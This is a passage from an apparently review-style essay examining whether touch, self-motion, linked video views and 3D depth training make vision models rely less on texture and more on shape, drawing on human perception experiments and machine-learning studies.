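People can come to rely more on texture even without touch or correction. In *Depth perception changes following adaptation to cue-dependent invariants* (Peveri, Barban and colleagues, 2025), participants used a joystick to turn a virtual surface whose texture and disparity always conflicted by the same amount, and they received no feedback on their accuracy. Afterwards, they gave texture more weight than before at every orientation tested. Two other groups, who turned only one cue while the other stayed still, showed no consistent shift. No group watched the same movement passively, so controlling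 the surface may not have been necessary for the shift. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that active experience automatically reduces the use of texture.

### How long the effect lasts

Meng and Zaidi (2011), in *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local*, found much larger effects, but they disappeared within seconds. Participants looked with one eye at virtual surfaces covered in random dots. Hollow surfaces of this kind tend to look like bulges, and those slanted left or right look hollow. The participants then traced the surface with a stylus that pushed back as if the surface were solid.

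After 40 seconds of touching, three observers saw the slanted surfaces correctly in more than 90% of trials. Five seconds after they stopped, the correct impression had started to fade, and by 15 seconds the illusion was back. The effect was also local. The observers were right in only 57% of trials when they judged a part of the surface about 4 degrees of visual angle from where they were touching, and a narrow gap between the two places removed most of the benefit.

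Clear visual evidence blocked the effect. On surfaces with a plaid pattern, whose lines reveal the curvature, people still saw the correct shape even when the stylus traced the opposite one. Meng and Zaidi had hoped that people would learn to judge slant from the flattening of the dots, but found no sign that they did. They take their results as evidence against Berkeley's view that touch has priority in our awareness of space.

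Other experiments suggest that the effects can last longer. Ernst and his co-authors reported that people began a new session with weights close to those at the end of the previous one, even 24 hours later. Van Beers and colleagues found the same tendency in their 20-degree experiment, but not in the 10-degree one. The task may explain why Meng and Zaidi's results differed. Their observers used one eye and had no disparity cue to turn to, so touch helped them interpret an ambiguous image without showing that some other visual cue was better. Each experiment also had only three to five observers, so the results can't rule out slower learning.

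How long touch's effect on vision lasts matters for machines because an image classifier normally receives only a picture. A touch signal that corrects vision only while the hand is on the object would be useful to a robot, but it would not help a classifier name a cat in a photograph. Touch during training would help the classifier only if it left a lasting change in how the model processes images.

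### From slant to object names

In all these experiments, texture is a cue to slant. The cue is how the pattern changes across the surface, and it matters little whether the pattern is dots, bricks or elephant skin. A model that uses texture as a shortcut for naming objects relies on which pattern it is, regardless of how the surface is oriented. A model could therefore rely heavily on texture to judge slant and very little to name objects, or the reverse. Ignoring texture gradients could even make a model worse at judging shape, since they help it work out solid form from a flat picture.

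Another difference is that slant estimates of 20 and 30 degrees can be averaged to 25, but the labels "cat" and "elephant" have no midpoint. A classifier can add up the evidence for each label, and training could change how much shape and texture contribute to the total, but it must still choose one label. Even with slant, Peveri and colleagues note that one cue tends to dominate when two conflict strongly. An image of a cat with elephant skin is probably closer to that case than to a 10-degree disagreement about a table's slant.

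The slant experiments therefore show that feedback from touch can change how much weight people give a visual cue, but not that touch makes people name objects by shape.

### Slant judgments in vision-language models

Some current models have trouble reporting slant from texture. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, gave vision-language models pictures of two flat, dotted surfaces meeting at a fold, with no shading, colour or outline cues. When asked for the slant in degrees, the models mostly gave one of a few round numbers, such as 0, 45 or −45, whatever the actual slant.

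The researchers found this pattern in all twelve recent models they tested, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7. One Gemini model answered −45 degrees for 301 of the 400 pictures. No model's answers accounted for more than 16% of the variation in the true slant, and the models performed at around chance when judging whether the fold pointed towards or away from the viewer. People also underestimated slant in earlier experiments with similar dot patterns, judging it to be only about 56% of its true size. But their answers increased with the actual slant, and they got the direction of the fold right about 86% of the time.

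The models' vision encoders, which turn an image into numbers for later parts to use, did capture the slant. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict the slant from the visual information that reaches the language model, and in three open models the formula accounted for 83% to 89% of the variation. They also trained one small model on labelled pictures of this kind, which reduced its average error from 48 degrees to less than 5, although its answers still bunched around certain values. They conclude that the main problem is turning the visual information into a numerical answer.

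Like the shape information inside ResNet-50, this information has little influence on the answers, so touch training that improved only the vision encoder might not change them. Here ordinary labels corrected most of the error without touch. But the pictures contained only one cue, so the experiment doesn't show whether a VLM would rely on texture or another cue when the two conflict. Models released after the first half of 2026 may also do better.

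### Training on paired touch and images

In much of the machine learning research on touch and images, the model learns which touch recording belongs with which picture. In the experiments on people, by contrast, participants misjudged a surface by sight and then felt the error.

The usual method is contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of related inputs together and pushes those of unrelated inputs apart. In *Touch and Go* (2022), the related inputs are a picture and a touch recording of the same surface, and the unrelated inputs are mismatched pictures and recordings. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for the recording. A common form of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

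$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between picture $i$ and recording $j$. Suppose there are three recordings. If the matching one has a similarity of 3 and the others have 1, the fraction is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If all three are equally similar, the fraction is one third and the loss is 1.10.

Any visual feature that helps pick out the right touch recording reduces the loss. If the recordings come from brick, grass and elephant skin, the useful features predict roughness, softness and wrinkles. The elephant's outline helps only indirectly, by suggesting what its skin feels like, while the visible wrinkles predict the feel directly and in every small patch. This training could therefore strengthen the features behind a texture shortcut.

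The sensors add to this risk. *Connecting Touch and Vision via Cross-Modal Prediction* (2019) describes a dataset of 195 objects touched by a robot arm with GelSight, a sensor with a soft surface that deforms on contact. GelSight measures texture and geometry in very fine detail, but the geometry is limited to the bumps and edges under a fingertip-sized pad. One touch might register the curve of a mug's handle, but not where the handle is on the mug. To learn that, a system would have to combine many touches and their positions, as Monty does with its small moving sensor. *ConViTac* (2025) likewise lists hardness, roughness and texture as the properties that people perceive by touch, and mentions grasping and classifying materials as common uses of touch sensors.

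People can also learn new links between how a surface looks and how it feels. In *Learning from vision-to-touch is different than learning from touch-to-vision*, Wismeijer, Gegenfurtner and Drewing (2012) trained people on objects in which glossiness had been artificially paired with hardness. They cite an earlier experiment in which people learned to associate an object's brightness with its stiffness after similar exposure. This kind of learning teaches people to predict more from surface appearance rather than to discount it.

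Researchers usually judge touch-image models on properties of materials. *Multimodal Visual-Tactile Representation Learning through Self-Supervised Contrastive Pre-Training* (2024) introduced MViTac, which matches touch with images and also compares inputs within each sense. The tests used touch recordings alone:

| Accuracy from touch alone, % | Twenty categories of material | Hard or soft | Rough or smooth |
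|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 18.6 | 66.1 | 56.3 |
| Earlier contrastive method from *Touch and Go* | 54.7 | 77.3 | 79.4 |
| MViTac | 57.6 | 86.2 | 82.1 |

*Tactile-Augmented Radiance Fields* (2024) uses the same three tests to compare sets of training data. A model could pass all three without representing any object's shape. The table's scores come from touch recordings, so they do not measure whether the training changed the visual features.

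*RETRO* (2025) describes earlier work that trained a touch encoder to match pretrained vision and language encoders, which were kept frozen. The touch encoder in such a system learns from images, but the vision encoder learns nothing from touch, so it relies on texture as much as before, however well the touch encoder performs.

A task such as predicting whether a grasp will succeed, which MViTac's developers also tried, should depend more on geometry. It is also closer to the human experiments, as is training robots on the results of their own actions. Training on depth avoids another part of the problem, because a depth map can record an object's overall shape without much of its fine surface detail.

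Models can learn from sound and images in the same way, by matching a picture or video frame to the sound recorded with it. A bark corresponds to the whole dog, so this doesn't limit learning to a small patch as touch does. But fur and outline both predict the bark, and the loss is equally low whichever the model uses. The sound of a struck object depends on its material as well as its size and form, so visible texture may again be the easier predictor.

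A limited search found no tests of touch-image or sound-image models on cue-conflict images, though some may exist. It did find tests of models trained on images alone or on images and text. For example, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) measured shape bias in vision-language models. It is therefore unclear whether learning from touch or sound reduces or increases a vision model's reliance on texture.

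The grasping experiments suggest a way to find out. Researchers could print many patterns on objects of each shape, so that the pattern no longer predicted the shape. They would then record touches from all over each object and train both encoders. A flat print can hardly be felt, so the pattern would help little in matching pictures to touches, while the object's shape would be useful. The comparison model would need to train on images of the same printed objects without the touch recordings.

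## Learning from movement and linked views

A learner that walks around a mug gets many different views of the same object without needing a touch sensor or a label. Contrastive learning through time trains networks on such linked views. Researchers have used it to train networks that group objects by shape instead of colour, even when the simulated training world contained only one object. But those networks also needed training images with much of the colour removed or altered, and the researchers did not test them on misleading textures.

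### Pulling neighbouring frames together

For each frame in a video, a program picks a second frame at most a few seconds away. It usually augments both, for example with random crops or colour changes. A network then turns each frame into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar to each other and less similar to the lists for other frames, as with paired touch and images.

For a frame $t$ and its neighbour $t'$, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, use the loss

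$$L_t = -\log \frac{e^{s(t,t')/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(t,k)/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between two lists, with a maximum of 1, and $k$ runs over the neighbour and the unrelated frames. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, and a frame showing a mug has a similarity of 0.9 to its neighbour and 0.6 to each of two unrelated frames, which gives a loss of 0.09. If the network's numbers change a lot when the handle turns out of sight, the similarity to the neighbour might fall to 0.7, and the loss would rise to 0.55. Training therefore reduces the influence of whatever changes within a few seconds, such as the mug's angle or its position in the picture. Giving every picture the same numbers would raise the loss to 1.10, because the neighbour would be no more similar than the unrelated frames, so the network has to find features that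 stay the same from moment to moment but differ between scenes.

The mug's solid form is one such feature. Its outline changes as the viewer moves, so a network that gives similar numbers to all the views must have learned more than any single outline. But the mug's colour and pattern also stay the same, and they are easier to use. A blue mug with white dots looks blue and dotted from every side, while its handle is hidden from some. Aubret, Teulière and Triesch (2024) warn in *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects* that methods of this kind tend to rely on texture or colour for this reason.

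Contrastive learning from still photographs, in which the two pictures in a pair are altered copies of one photograph, provides a baseline for video-trained networks. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports results on the original cue-conflict test for many networks trained without labels, most of which had a strong texture bias. Networks trained with SimCLR, a common contrastive method, based 58% to 61% of their decisions on texture, so their shape bias was about 40%, compared with 22% for the label-trained ResNet-50. A video-trained network that scored 40% would therefore not show that movement had helped.

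### A chick chamber with one object

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) report the most detailed test of linked views in *Computational origins of shape perception*. They trained vision transformers with one, three, six or nine layers, starting from random weights. They treated frames within a window of three, or about 0.3 seconds, as neighbours.

The test used sixteen objects that combined four shapes with four colours. The shape score is the average similarity between the network's representations of objects with the same shape, and the colour score is the average for objects with the same colour. A network that represents a red square and a red star almost identically has a high colour score. Unlike shape bias, these scores don't require the network to name anything. Untrained transformers scored about 0.07 for shape and 0.90 for colour, probably because pictures of two red objects contain similar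 pixel values.

The researchers first trained the transformers on video from head cameras that graduate students wore during ordinary days. After training on 80,000 frames, a little over two hours of video, the three larger networks scored 0.63 to 0.71 for shape and 0.21 to 0.30 for colour. The one-layer network still grouped objects by colour. The results were similar with more realistic test objects.

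Such video shows many objects and places, so the researchers couldn't tell from it which experiences mattered. They therefore also used a much simpler environment, the chamber of a newborn chick.

In the original animal experiment, Justin Wood raised chicks in a white chamber whose only object was an image on a screen. The object turned once every six seconds and had two faces, each with its own shape and colour. The chicks still developed shape perception. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a related experiment. For a week, 35 chicks lived with one virtual object, which they saw from only a 60-degree range of angles. In the second week, one screen showed that object and another showed a new one. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object, even when they saw it from new angles. Networks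 trained on simulated views of the chamber also learned to recognise objects from new angles.

For the 2025 study, the researchers rebuilt the two-faced object's chamber in a video game engine. A simulated chick walked to random places while looking at the object, and at each stop it turned its head in all directions for 9.5 seconds. This produced 80,000 training images. The researchers then took away parts of the experience:

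- **Shuffled frames:** the pictures were the same, but in random order.
- **No head movement:** the chick stared at the object at each stop.
- **Teleporting:** the chick jumped between 49 positions, so it never saw the views along the way.
- **Restricted teleporting:** the chick could jump only nearer to and farther from the object, or only left and right.

They also trained a CNN with the same time-based method. Each cell in the table gives the shape score and then the colour score.

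| Training experience | 3-layer transformer | 6-layer transformer | 9-layer transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.18 / 0.78 |
| Full exploration | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.82 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| Shuffled frames | 0.18 / 0.85 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.60 | 0.14 / 0.84 |
| No head movement | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.96 / 0.03 |
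| Teleporting | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| Nearer and farther only | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.94 / 0.03 |
| Left and right only | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.03 |

With full exploration, the larger transformers came to group objects by shape. When the chick's movement was limited, the six-layer and nine-layer transformers ended with scores of about 0.2 for both shape and colour. They had largely stopped grouping by colour but had not started grouping by shape. Most of the fall in the colour score happened without varied views, so varied views seem to explain the rise in the shape score better than the fall in the colour score.

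Shuffling the frames prevented shape learning, but it did more than remove information about time. It also trained the model to represent unrelated views similarly when they ended up next to each other. A fairer control would have paired each picture with an altered copy of itself, as SimCLR does. The researchers also tested two methods that don't use time. An autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing pictures, developed partial shape perception, and GreedyInfoMax developed none. But these methods differ from the time-based one in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of linking views.

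Unlike the other networks, the three-layer transformer did better with left and right movement only than with full exploration. Each score averages three runs, and under full exploration they varied so much that the difference between shape and colour was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Pandey and colleagues therefore trained ten more of these networks in each condition. Nine of the ten developed shape perception with full exploration, compared with four of the ten with left and right movement only. If the two conditions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about 6% of the time. Repeating the whole set of experiments with a different object in the chamber gave the same general pattern, which is stronger evidence.

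The CNN learned shape in every condition except shuffling, and it gained almost nothing from head turns or walking between positions. The researchers attribute this to the way a CNN applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which builds in assumptions about space that a transformer has to learn from varied views. The result weakens the case for movement as a remedy, because researchers first documented texture reliance in CNNs.

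### Removing colour from the training images

All the chamber experiments used five augmentations: blurring, random cropping, mirror flipping, turning 20% of the images grey and randomly changing the colours of 80%. To find out which mattered, Pandey and colleagues returned to the students' head-camera video and trained networks with one augmentation at a time, or none.

Without image augmentation, the transformers relied on colour as much as they had before training, with colour scores above 0.9 and shape scores of at most 0.05. Blurring, cropping or flipping alone made little difference. Greyscale alone raised the shape scores of the three larger networks to between 0.72 and 0.79, and random colour changes raised them to between 0.78 and 0.85. The pattern was the same with two other collections of head-camera video.

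Linked views alone did not move these networks away from colour, as one would expect from the loss. A red ball stays red from one frame to the next, so its colour helps match the two frames. If a program makes the ball purple in one frame and orange in the other, colour no longer helps, but shape still does.

The same experiment also casts doubt on the study's conclusion that shape perception requires a large enough network. The researchers inferred this because the one-layer transformer had failed to learn shape with all five augmentations. Yet with random colour changes alone, it scored 0.84 for shape and 0.15 for colour.

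Animals do not see randomly recoloured images, but Pandey and colleagues suggest that the eye has a similar effect. Cones, the cells that detect colour, make up only about 5% of the light receptors in the human retina and are densest at its centre. The researchers built an artificial retina that kept colour inside a small central disc and turned the rest of each image grey. They used no other augmentations.

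| Radius of the coloured disc, in pixels | Share of the image in colour | Shape scores, three larger transformers | Colour scores, three larger transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.63 to 0.79 | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| 7.5 (closest to the human eye) | 0.2% | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.7% | 0.26 to 0.42 | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| 30 | 2.8% | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The most human-like disc covers so little of the image that training with it was almost the same as training on greyscale video, and removing all the colour worked about as well. Colour in less than 3% of the image was enough to keep the networks reliant on colour.

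A more realistic retina also blurred and distorted the edges of the image, enlarged the centre and moved it towards whatever was moving most. With it, the three-layer transformer had equal shape and colour scores (0.44) on the original sixteen objects. On two other sets, its shape score was higher than its colour score (0.47 to 0.23 and 0.60 to 0.18). The simpler retina worked by removing colour, which a program can also do to still photographs, so that benefit does not require a body.

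### Colour is not texture

None of these tests set shape against texture, and a network can favour shape over colour but texture over shape. Tartaglini and colleagues mention a 2017 study by Ritter and others, which found that CNNs with standard training grouped new objects by shape rather than colour, although such networks usually classify cue-conflict images by texture.

The augmentations that reduced the use of colour may not reduce the use of texture. Elephant skin is still wrinkled after a program turns it grey or purple, and the wrinkles still match from one frame to the next. The networks in the chick study also had little chance to learn fine textures, because their training images were only 64 by 64 pixels. At higher resolution, the same method might teach a network to rely on texture.

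Schaumlöffel and colleagues provide some evidence on this point using Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,600 hours of head-camera video. They cropped each frame around where a gaze-prediction model estimated the wearer was looking. After training a ResNet-50 with the time-based loss, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its representations to classify photographs of textures. Accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 47.2% for a network that learned from whole frames without linking them in time. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (49.6% against 49.5%).

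The cropping and the use of time changed together, so the close-up crops may explain the gain. A network can also represent texture well without relying on it to name objects. Still, the result gives no reason to expect linked views to make a network discard texture.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose network, embodied views and a realistic sensor are together sufficient for shape perception. They do not claim that these conditions are necessary, or that shape perception requires movement. They point out that most vision models perform well after training on still images with artificial augmentations.

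### Video of object play and children's lives

Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test of linked views in *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play*. They used head-camera videos of people turning objects in their hands. The 360 objects included cups, toy animals and model vehicles. They trained two networks that differed only in their training pairs. One learned from pairs of altered copies of the same frame, and the other learned from pairs of different frames from the same video.

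On objects that neither network had seen, linking different frames raised accuracy from 46.5% to 73.8%, about as high as training with labels (73.6%). Linking frames only two-thirds of a second apart produced most of the gain. So linked views can greatly help a network recognise new members of a category. But both networks trained with greyscale and random colour changes, and a new toy giraffe resembles the others in its patches as well as its shape, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network used the patches or the shape.

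Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, showed that networks could learn useful visual categories from video from head cameras worn by three young children. Tartaglini and colleagues tested a network trained on such video. It mostly chose shape on white backgrounds but mostly texture on the original conflict images. A ResNet-50 trained without labels on still photographs chose shape more often on white backgrounds, nearly 100% of the time, although the two networks had different designs.

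In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks of the same design on 194 hours of video from one child, one on short clips and the other on single frames. Both networks learned by filling in hidden parts of the picture rather than by contrastive learning. The researchers then trained both to name objects, using 2% of the ImageNet training images.

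The video network was 12 percentage points more accurate on restyled photographs, 9 points on sketches and 4 points on silhouettes. The researchers suggest it may be more sensitive to shape and less to texture. However, it was also 12 points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs (69% against 57%), so its advantage on restyled ones could come from better recognition in general. It also had to fill in a larger share of each picture, 90% instead of 80%, which the researchers mention as another possible cause.

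Video from sources other than head cameras can also be useful. In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) collected online videos that matched ImageNet's categories and trained a network called VITO on frames up to 2.56 seconds apart. They tested it on edge drawings, conflict images, and blurred and noisy pictures, all of which make texture misleading or less useful.

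| Network | Training | Difference from human accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VITO | Linked frames from online videos | 0.157 |
| MoCLR | Contrastive learning on photographs | 0.190 |
| Shape-trained network | Ordinary and restyled photographs | 0.203 |
| Standard network | Labelled photographs | 0.215 |
| R3M | Linked frames and language from head-camera video | 0.392 |

VITO came closest to people, and its errors were the most like theirs. But the score combines conflict images with the other kinds, so it doesn't show how often VITO followed the texture. VITO was also trained on different pictures than the photograph-trained networks, and it used a component that learns which parts of a frame to attend to.

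R3M did worst even though it learned from the kind of head-camera video people might record in daily life. Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect its training videos had too little in common with ImageNet, since it classified only 13% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. In this comparison, the content of the videos may have mattered more than whether a moving person recorded them.

### Choosing movements or only receiving views

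A learner watching a recording gets linked views but can't decide where to go. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether controlling the movement matters in kittens. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for daily sessions in a small carousel with striped walls. One kitten walked around, and bars moved the other by the same amount in a basket. Both kittens saw much the same thing, but only the walking kitten controlled what they saw.

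The walking kittens learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid an apparent drop under glass. The carried kittens did not, although they caught up after a few days of moving freely. These tests measured how well the kittens used sight to guide movement, not how well they recognized objects, so they don't show that a passive viewer would rely more on texture.

According to Aubret and colleagues, Harman, Humphrey and Goodale (1999) had one group of people turn unfamiliar objects while watching them and another watch recordings of the same views. The people who had turned the objects later recognised them better. Aubret and colleagues suggest that knowing which action caused each change in view helped them, though closer attention might also explain it.

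Contrastive learning through time cannot reproduce this difference. Its loss depends only on the frames and their timing, so a network would learn the same thing from a replay as from the original walk. Movement matters only because it determines which views the network receives. Even in the chick simulations, the network did not control the simulated chick, which a program moved at random.

Some views are more useful than others. For *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024), Yu, Aubret and colleagues used head cameras and eye trackers to record 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing with 24 toys. They then trained networks on small crops from the video. The networks recognised the toys with 86.3% accuracy when trained on crops centred on the toddlers' gaze, 83.8% with crops from the middle of the frame, and 73.6% with crops from random places.

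Toddlers also looked for longer than adults at the toys they were holding. Networks trained on the toddlers' recordings did best when frames up to 1.5 seconds apart counted as neighbours, probably because a longer look makes it more likely that frames that far apart show the same toy. With adults' recordings, longer windows just made the results worse. But the networks only had to recognise the same 24 toys, which they might have done by colour or pattern.

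In the Ego4D study, cropping frames around the predicted gaze rather than the middle raised ResNet-50's average accuracy at recognising individual objects from 62.8% to 67.0%. The gain for object categories was less than half a percentage point.

Aubret and colleagues tested the value of knowing the action. They gave a network pairs of views together with the movement that linked them, such as how far an object had turned. The total loss was

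$$L = L_{\text{views}} + \lambda L_{\text{action}}$$

The first term pulls the two views together, as before. The second makes a representation of the movement match one computed from both views, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Turning a plain blue teapot halfway round puts the handle where the spout was but doesn't change the colour, so the positions of the parts help with the second term and the colour doesn't. A surface pattern could also help, because it moves across the picture as the teapot turns.

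Adding the action raised accuracy from 80.2% to 81.3% on one set of object videos and from 39.0% to 42.8% on a much smaller set. The benefit was harder to detect with a very large training set. A more relevant result came from removing the random colour changes from training on simulated toys. The network that only linked views over time became much less accurate, while the one that also used the action remained accurate.

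This suggests that information about movement can partly replace colour augmentation, although the researchers did not test the networks on conflict images. The movements also came from existing recordings and simulations, so the network received information about what had changed the view but did not control where the camera pointed. A related method uses geometry more directly by predicting the camera's movement from the images.

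## Learning from depth and self-motion

Contrastive learning through time only requires two views of a mug to have similar representations, and a model can achieve this using the mug's colour or pattern. A stricter task is to work out where the camera was for each view and how far away each part of the mug was. The model can't do this from the pattern alone, because a dotted mug and a plain mug of the same shape have the same depths.

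Engineers have given learners this kind of geometry by training networks to predict depth and camera position from pictures, and by building Monty, a system that receives depth directly and assembles a 3D model of each object. Both can recognise solid form well, but no one has tested either with textures that suggest the wrong object. The most direct evidence on shape bias comes from a 2024 experiment in which a simpler kind of 3D training produced small gains.

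### Predicting depth and camera position

VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer), released in 2025, estimates the layout of a scene from several pictures of it. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal et al., 2025) describes its design. The vision encoder DINOv2 first processes each picture. Further layers alternate between relating patches within one picture and across all of them. VGGT then predicts the position and lens settings of each camera, the depth and 3D position of every pixel, and the paths of points from one picture to the next. Public 3D datasets supply the correct answers during training.

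For depth, the network also predicts how confident it is at each pixel. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L_{\text{depth}} = \sum_i \left( c_i\,|\hat{D}_i - D_i| + c_i\,|\nabla\hat{D}_i - \nabla D_i| - \alpha \log c_i \right)$$

where $D_i$ is the true depth at pixel $i$, $\hat{D}_i$ is the predicted depth and $c_i$ is the confidence. The first term penalises errors in depth. The second penalises errors in how depth changes between neighbouring pixels, which matters at edges and on slopes. Both count for more when confidence is high, so the network could reduce them by never being confident. The last term, whose strength is $\alpha$, discourages that.

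If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and only the first and last terms matter, the loss at a pixel is lowest when $c_i$ equals 0.2 divided by the size of the error. The best confidence is therefore 2 for an error of 0.1 and 0.5 for an error of 0.4. The network learns to assign high confidence to pixels where its error is likely to be small.

This loss does not discourage the use of texture. To judge depth from two views, a network has to find the same point in both, and dots or wrinkles on a surface make that easier. The training therefore encourages VGGT to keep track of surface patterns as well as represent geometry.

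### Finding the odd one out

In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) used VGGT to examine how people might learn to see 3D shape. Each trial had two pictures of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, which the viewer had to pick out. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs and lamps, and others were abstract shapes generated by a program. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials online, with no feedback after six practice trials.

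VGGT had no training on the task. The researchers gave it the pictures two at a time and recorded its average confidence for each pair. Confidence should be higher when both pictures show the same object, because more of their points correspond. They then averaged the confidence for the two pairs that included each picture, and took the picture with the lowest average as the model's choice. For example, if confidence were 9 for the matching pair and 4 and 5 for the other two, the pictures would average 6.5, 7 and 4.5, and the model's choice would be the third. DINOv2 processes one picture at a time, so its choice was the picture whose representation was least similar to those of the other two.

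The researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100%:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

VGGT scored 83.0%, people 78.9% and DINOv2 28.5%. If chance is one in three, these scores correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% of trials correct. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Larger image models do better than smaller ones on this task, but Bonnen and colleagues found that even the largest scored far below people.

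DINOv2 scored low even though a DINOv2 model did well on the visual anagrams that Doshi and colleagues used for their Configural Shape Score. The anagrams test whether a model recognises how parts are arranged in a flat picture, which is different from recognising a solid object from a new side.

The comparison doesn't establish that depth and camera signals caused the improvement. VGGT also has additional layers and can process two pictures together, and the researchers used a different method to obtain its answers. DUSt3R, MASt3R and π³ also learn geometry from multiple views, but they did not reach human accuracy. A cleaner test would be to train VGGT's design on the same pictures without depth or camera targets.

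VGGT's performance also resembled people's in its details. When Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by how clearly the model's confidence separated the matching pair from the others, human accuracy ranged from 63.0% in the least clear group to 92.5% in the clearest. People also took about a second longer on the trials that VGGT solved only in its late layers than on those it solved early. The correlations were around 0.8, but they were between group averages, which hide much of the variation between trials. After the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, the correlation between solution layer and reaction time was only 0.159. They note that people and VGGT may find the same trials difficult without solving them in the same way.

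The task doesn't settle whether the model relies on texture, because no picture has a conflicting texture. A simple variation would give the odd object the same pattern as one of the matching pictures and give the other matching picture a different pattern, so that matching by texture would lead to the wrong answer. VGGT might do badly on such trials, because real surfaces rarely change their pattern between views, so its training does little to teach it to match a dotted mug with a striped one.

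VGGT's task did not require naming objects. Bonnen and colleagues describe its DINOv2 encoder as frozen, so the geometry VGGT learned is in the later layers. A classifier that used only the encoder would not benefit from those layers.

VGGT's training signals resemble information that people get from their two eyes and from sensing their own movement, so the model has grounding, but it has no embodied experience. It learns from recorded scenes, and it is trained to predict the camera positions, which don't result from its own actions. Bonnen and colleagues add that these positions are in a coordinate system for the whole scene instead of one centred on the viewer, and that the depth values are unlike the disparities between two eyes.

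### Geometry and familiar appearance

A network could predict depth by matching points across views or by using the usual shapes of objects it recognises. Bratulić and colleagues found evidence that VGGT does both.

They first looked for a basic rule of two-view geometry. If a point appears at position $x_1$ in one picture, its position $x_2$ in the other must lie on a particular line. The rule is

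$$x_2^{\top} F x_1 = 0$$

where $F$ is a 3 by 3 matrix that depends on the two cameras. VGGT never receives this matrix as a training target. The researchers trained small networks to recover it from VGGT's internal activity, and their accuracy improved sharply around layers 12 to 14. Just before those layers, some of VGGT's attention heads, the units that relate patches to one another, matched corresponding points across the pictures. Switching off only four heads in one layer badly damaged VGGT's estimates of camera position, while switching off heads in random early or late layers had little effect.

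Some early layers also matched parts that merely looked alike, such as two different legs of a chair. When the researchers covered matching points with white squares, about half of the heads that had matched them still did. The model was filling in the covered points, probably from the surroundings and patterns learned in training. This helps when the inference is right, but it also means that a good reconstruction doesn't prove the model measured the geometry.

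Models that estimate depth from one image can mistake flat pictures for solid objects. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements on flat or gently curved surfaces. All six depth models they tested predicted solid structure that wasn't there. Removing the surroundings could make the error worse. In one example, a model correctly treated a painted road as flat in the full scene, but predicted obstacles when it was given only the painted part.

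The researchers also measured false curvature in the predicted depth, which scored about 861 for an illusion and 54 for an edited version without one. Learning to predict depth therefore does not protect a model from misleading surfaces. These models have learned something like a texture shortcut for depth, because shading and converging lines usually indicate solid form, and the models rely on them even when they are only painted on.

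A real second view can help because the pattern on a flat poster shifts between two cameras as any flat surface would, however deep the painted scene looks. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of nearly 3,000 scenes with pictures, screens, mirrors and other illusions. Most of it was used for training, and 617 frames were kept for testing. The single-image models made errors on pictures and replayed videos, while methods that match points between views failed on mirrors and glass. According to Nguyen and colleagues, standard two-camera methods did very well on the dataset's richly textured illusions.

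This supports part of the argument for movement, because a second viewpoint can reveal that a surface is flat. But the methods work by using the pattern to match points between views, rather than ignoring it. They also need both views when they make the judgment, and an image classifier usually has only one.

### Shape bias before and after 3D training

In *Enhancing 2D Representation Learning with a 3D Prior*, Aygün, Dhar and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning geometry changes how a network classifies objects. They further trained DINOv2 to reconstruct a 3D scene from a single photograph.

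A new part of the network converted DINOv2's output into three flat grids of features, set at right angles to one another. From these grids, a small network calculated the colour and density at any point in space. The program then followed a line from a fixed camera through each pixel, combined the values at 16 points along it, and produced a picture and a depth map. The main parts of the loss were

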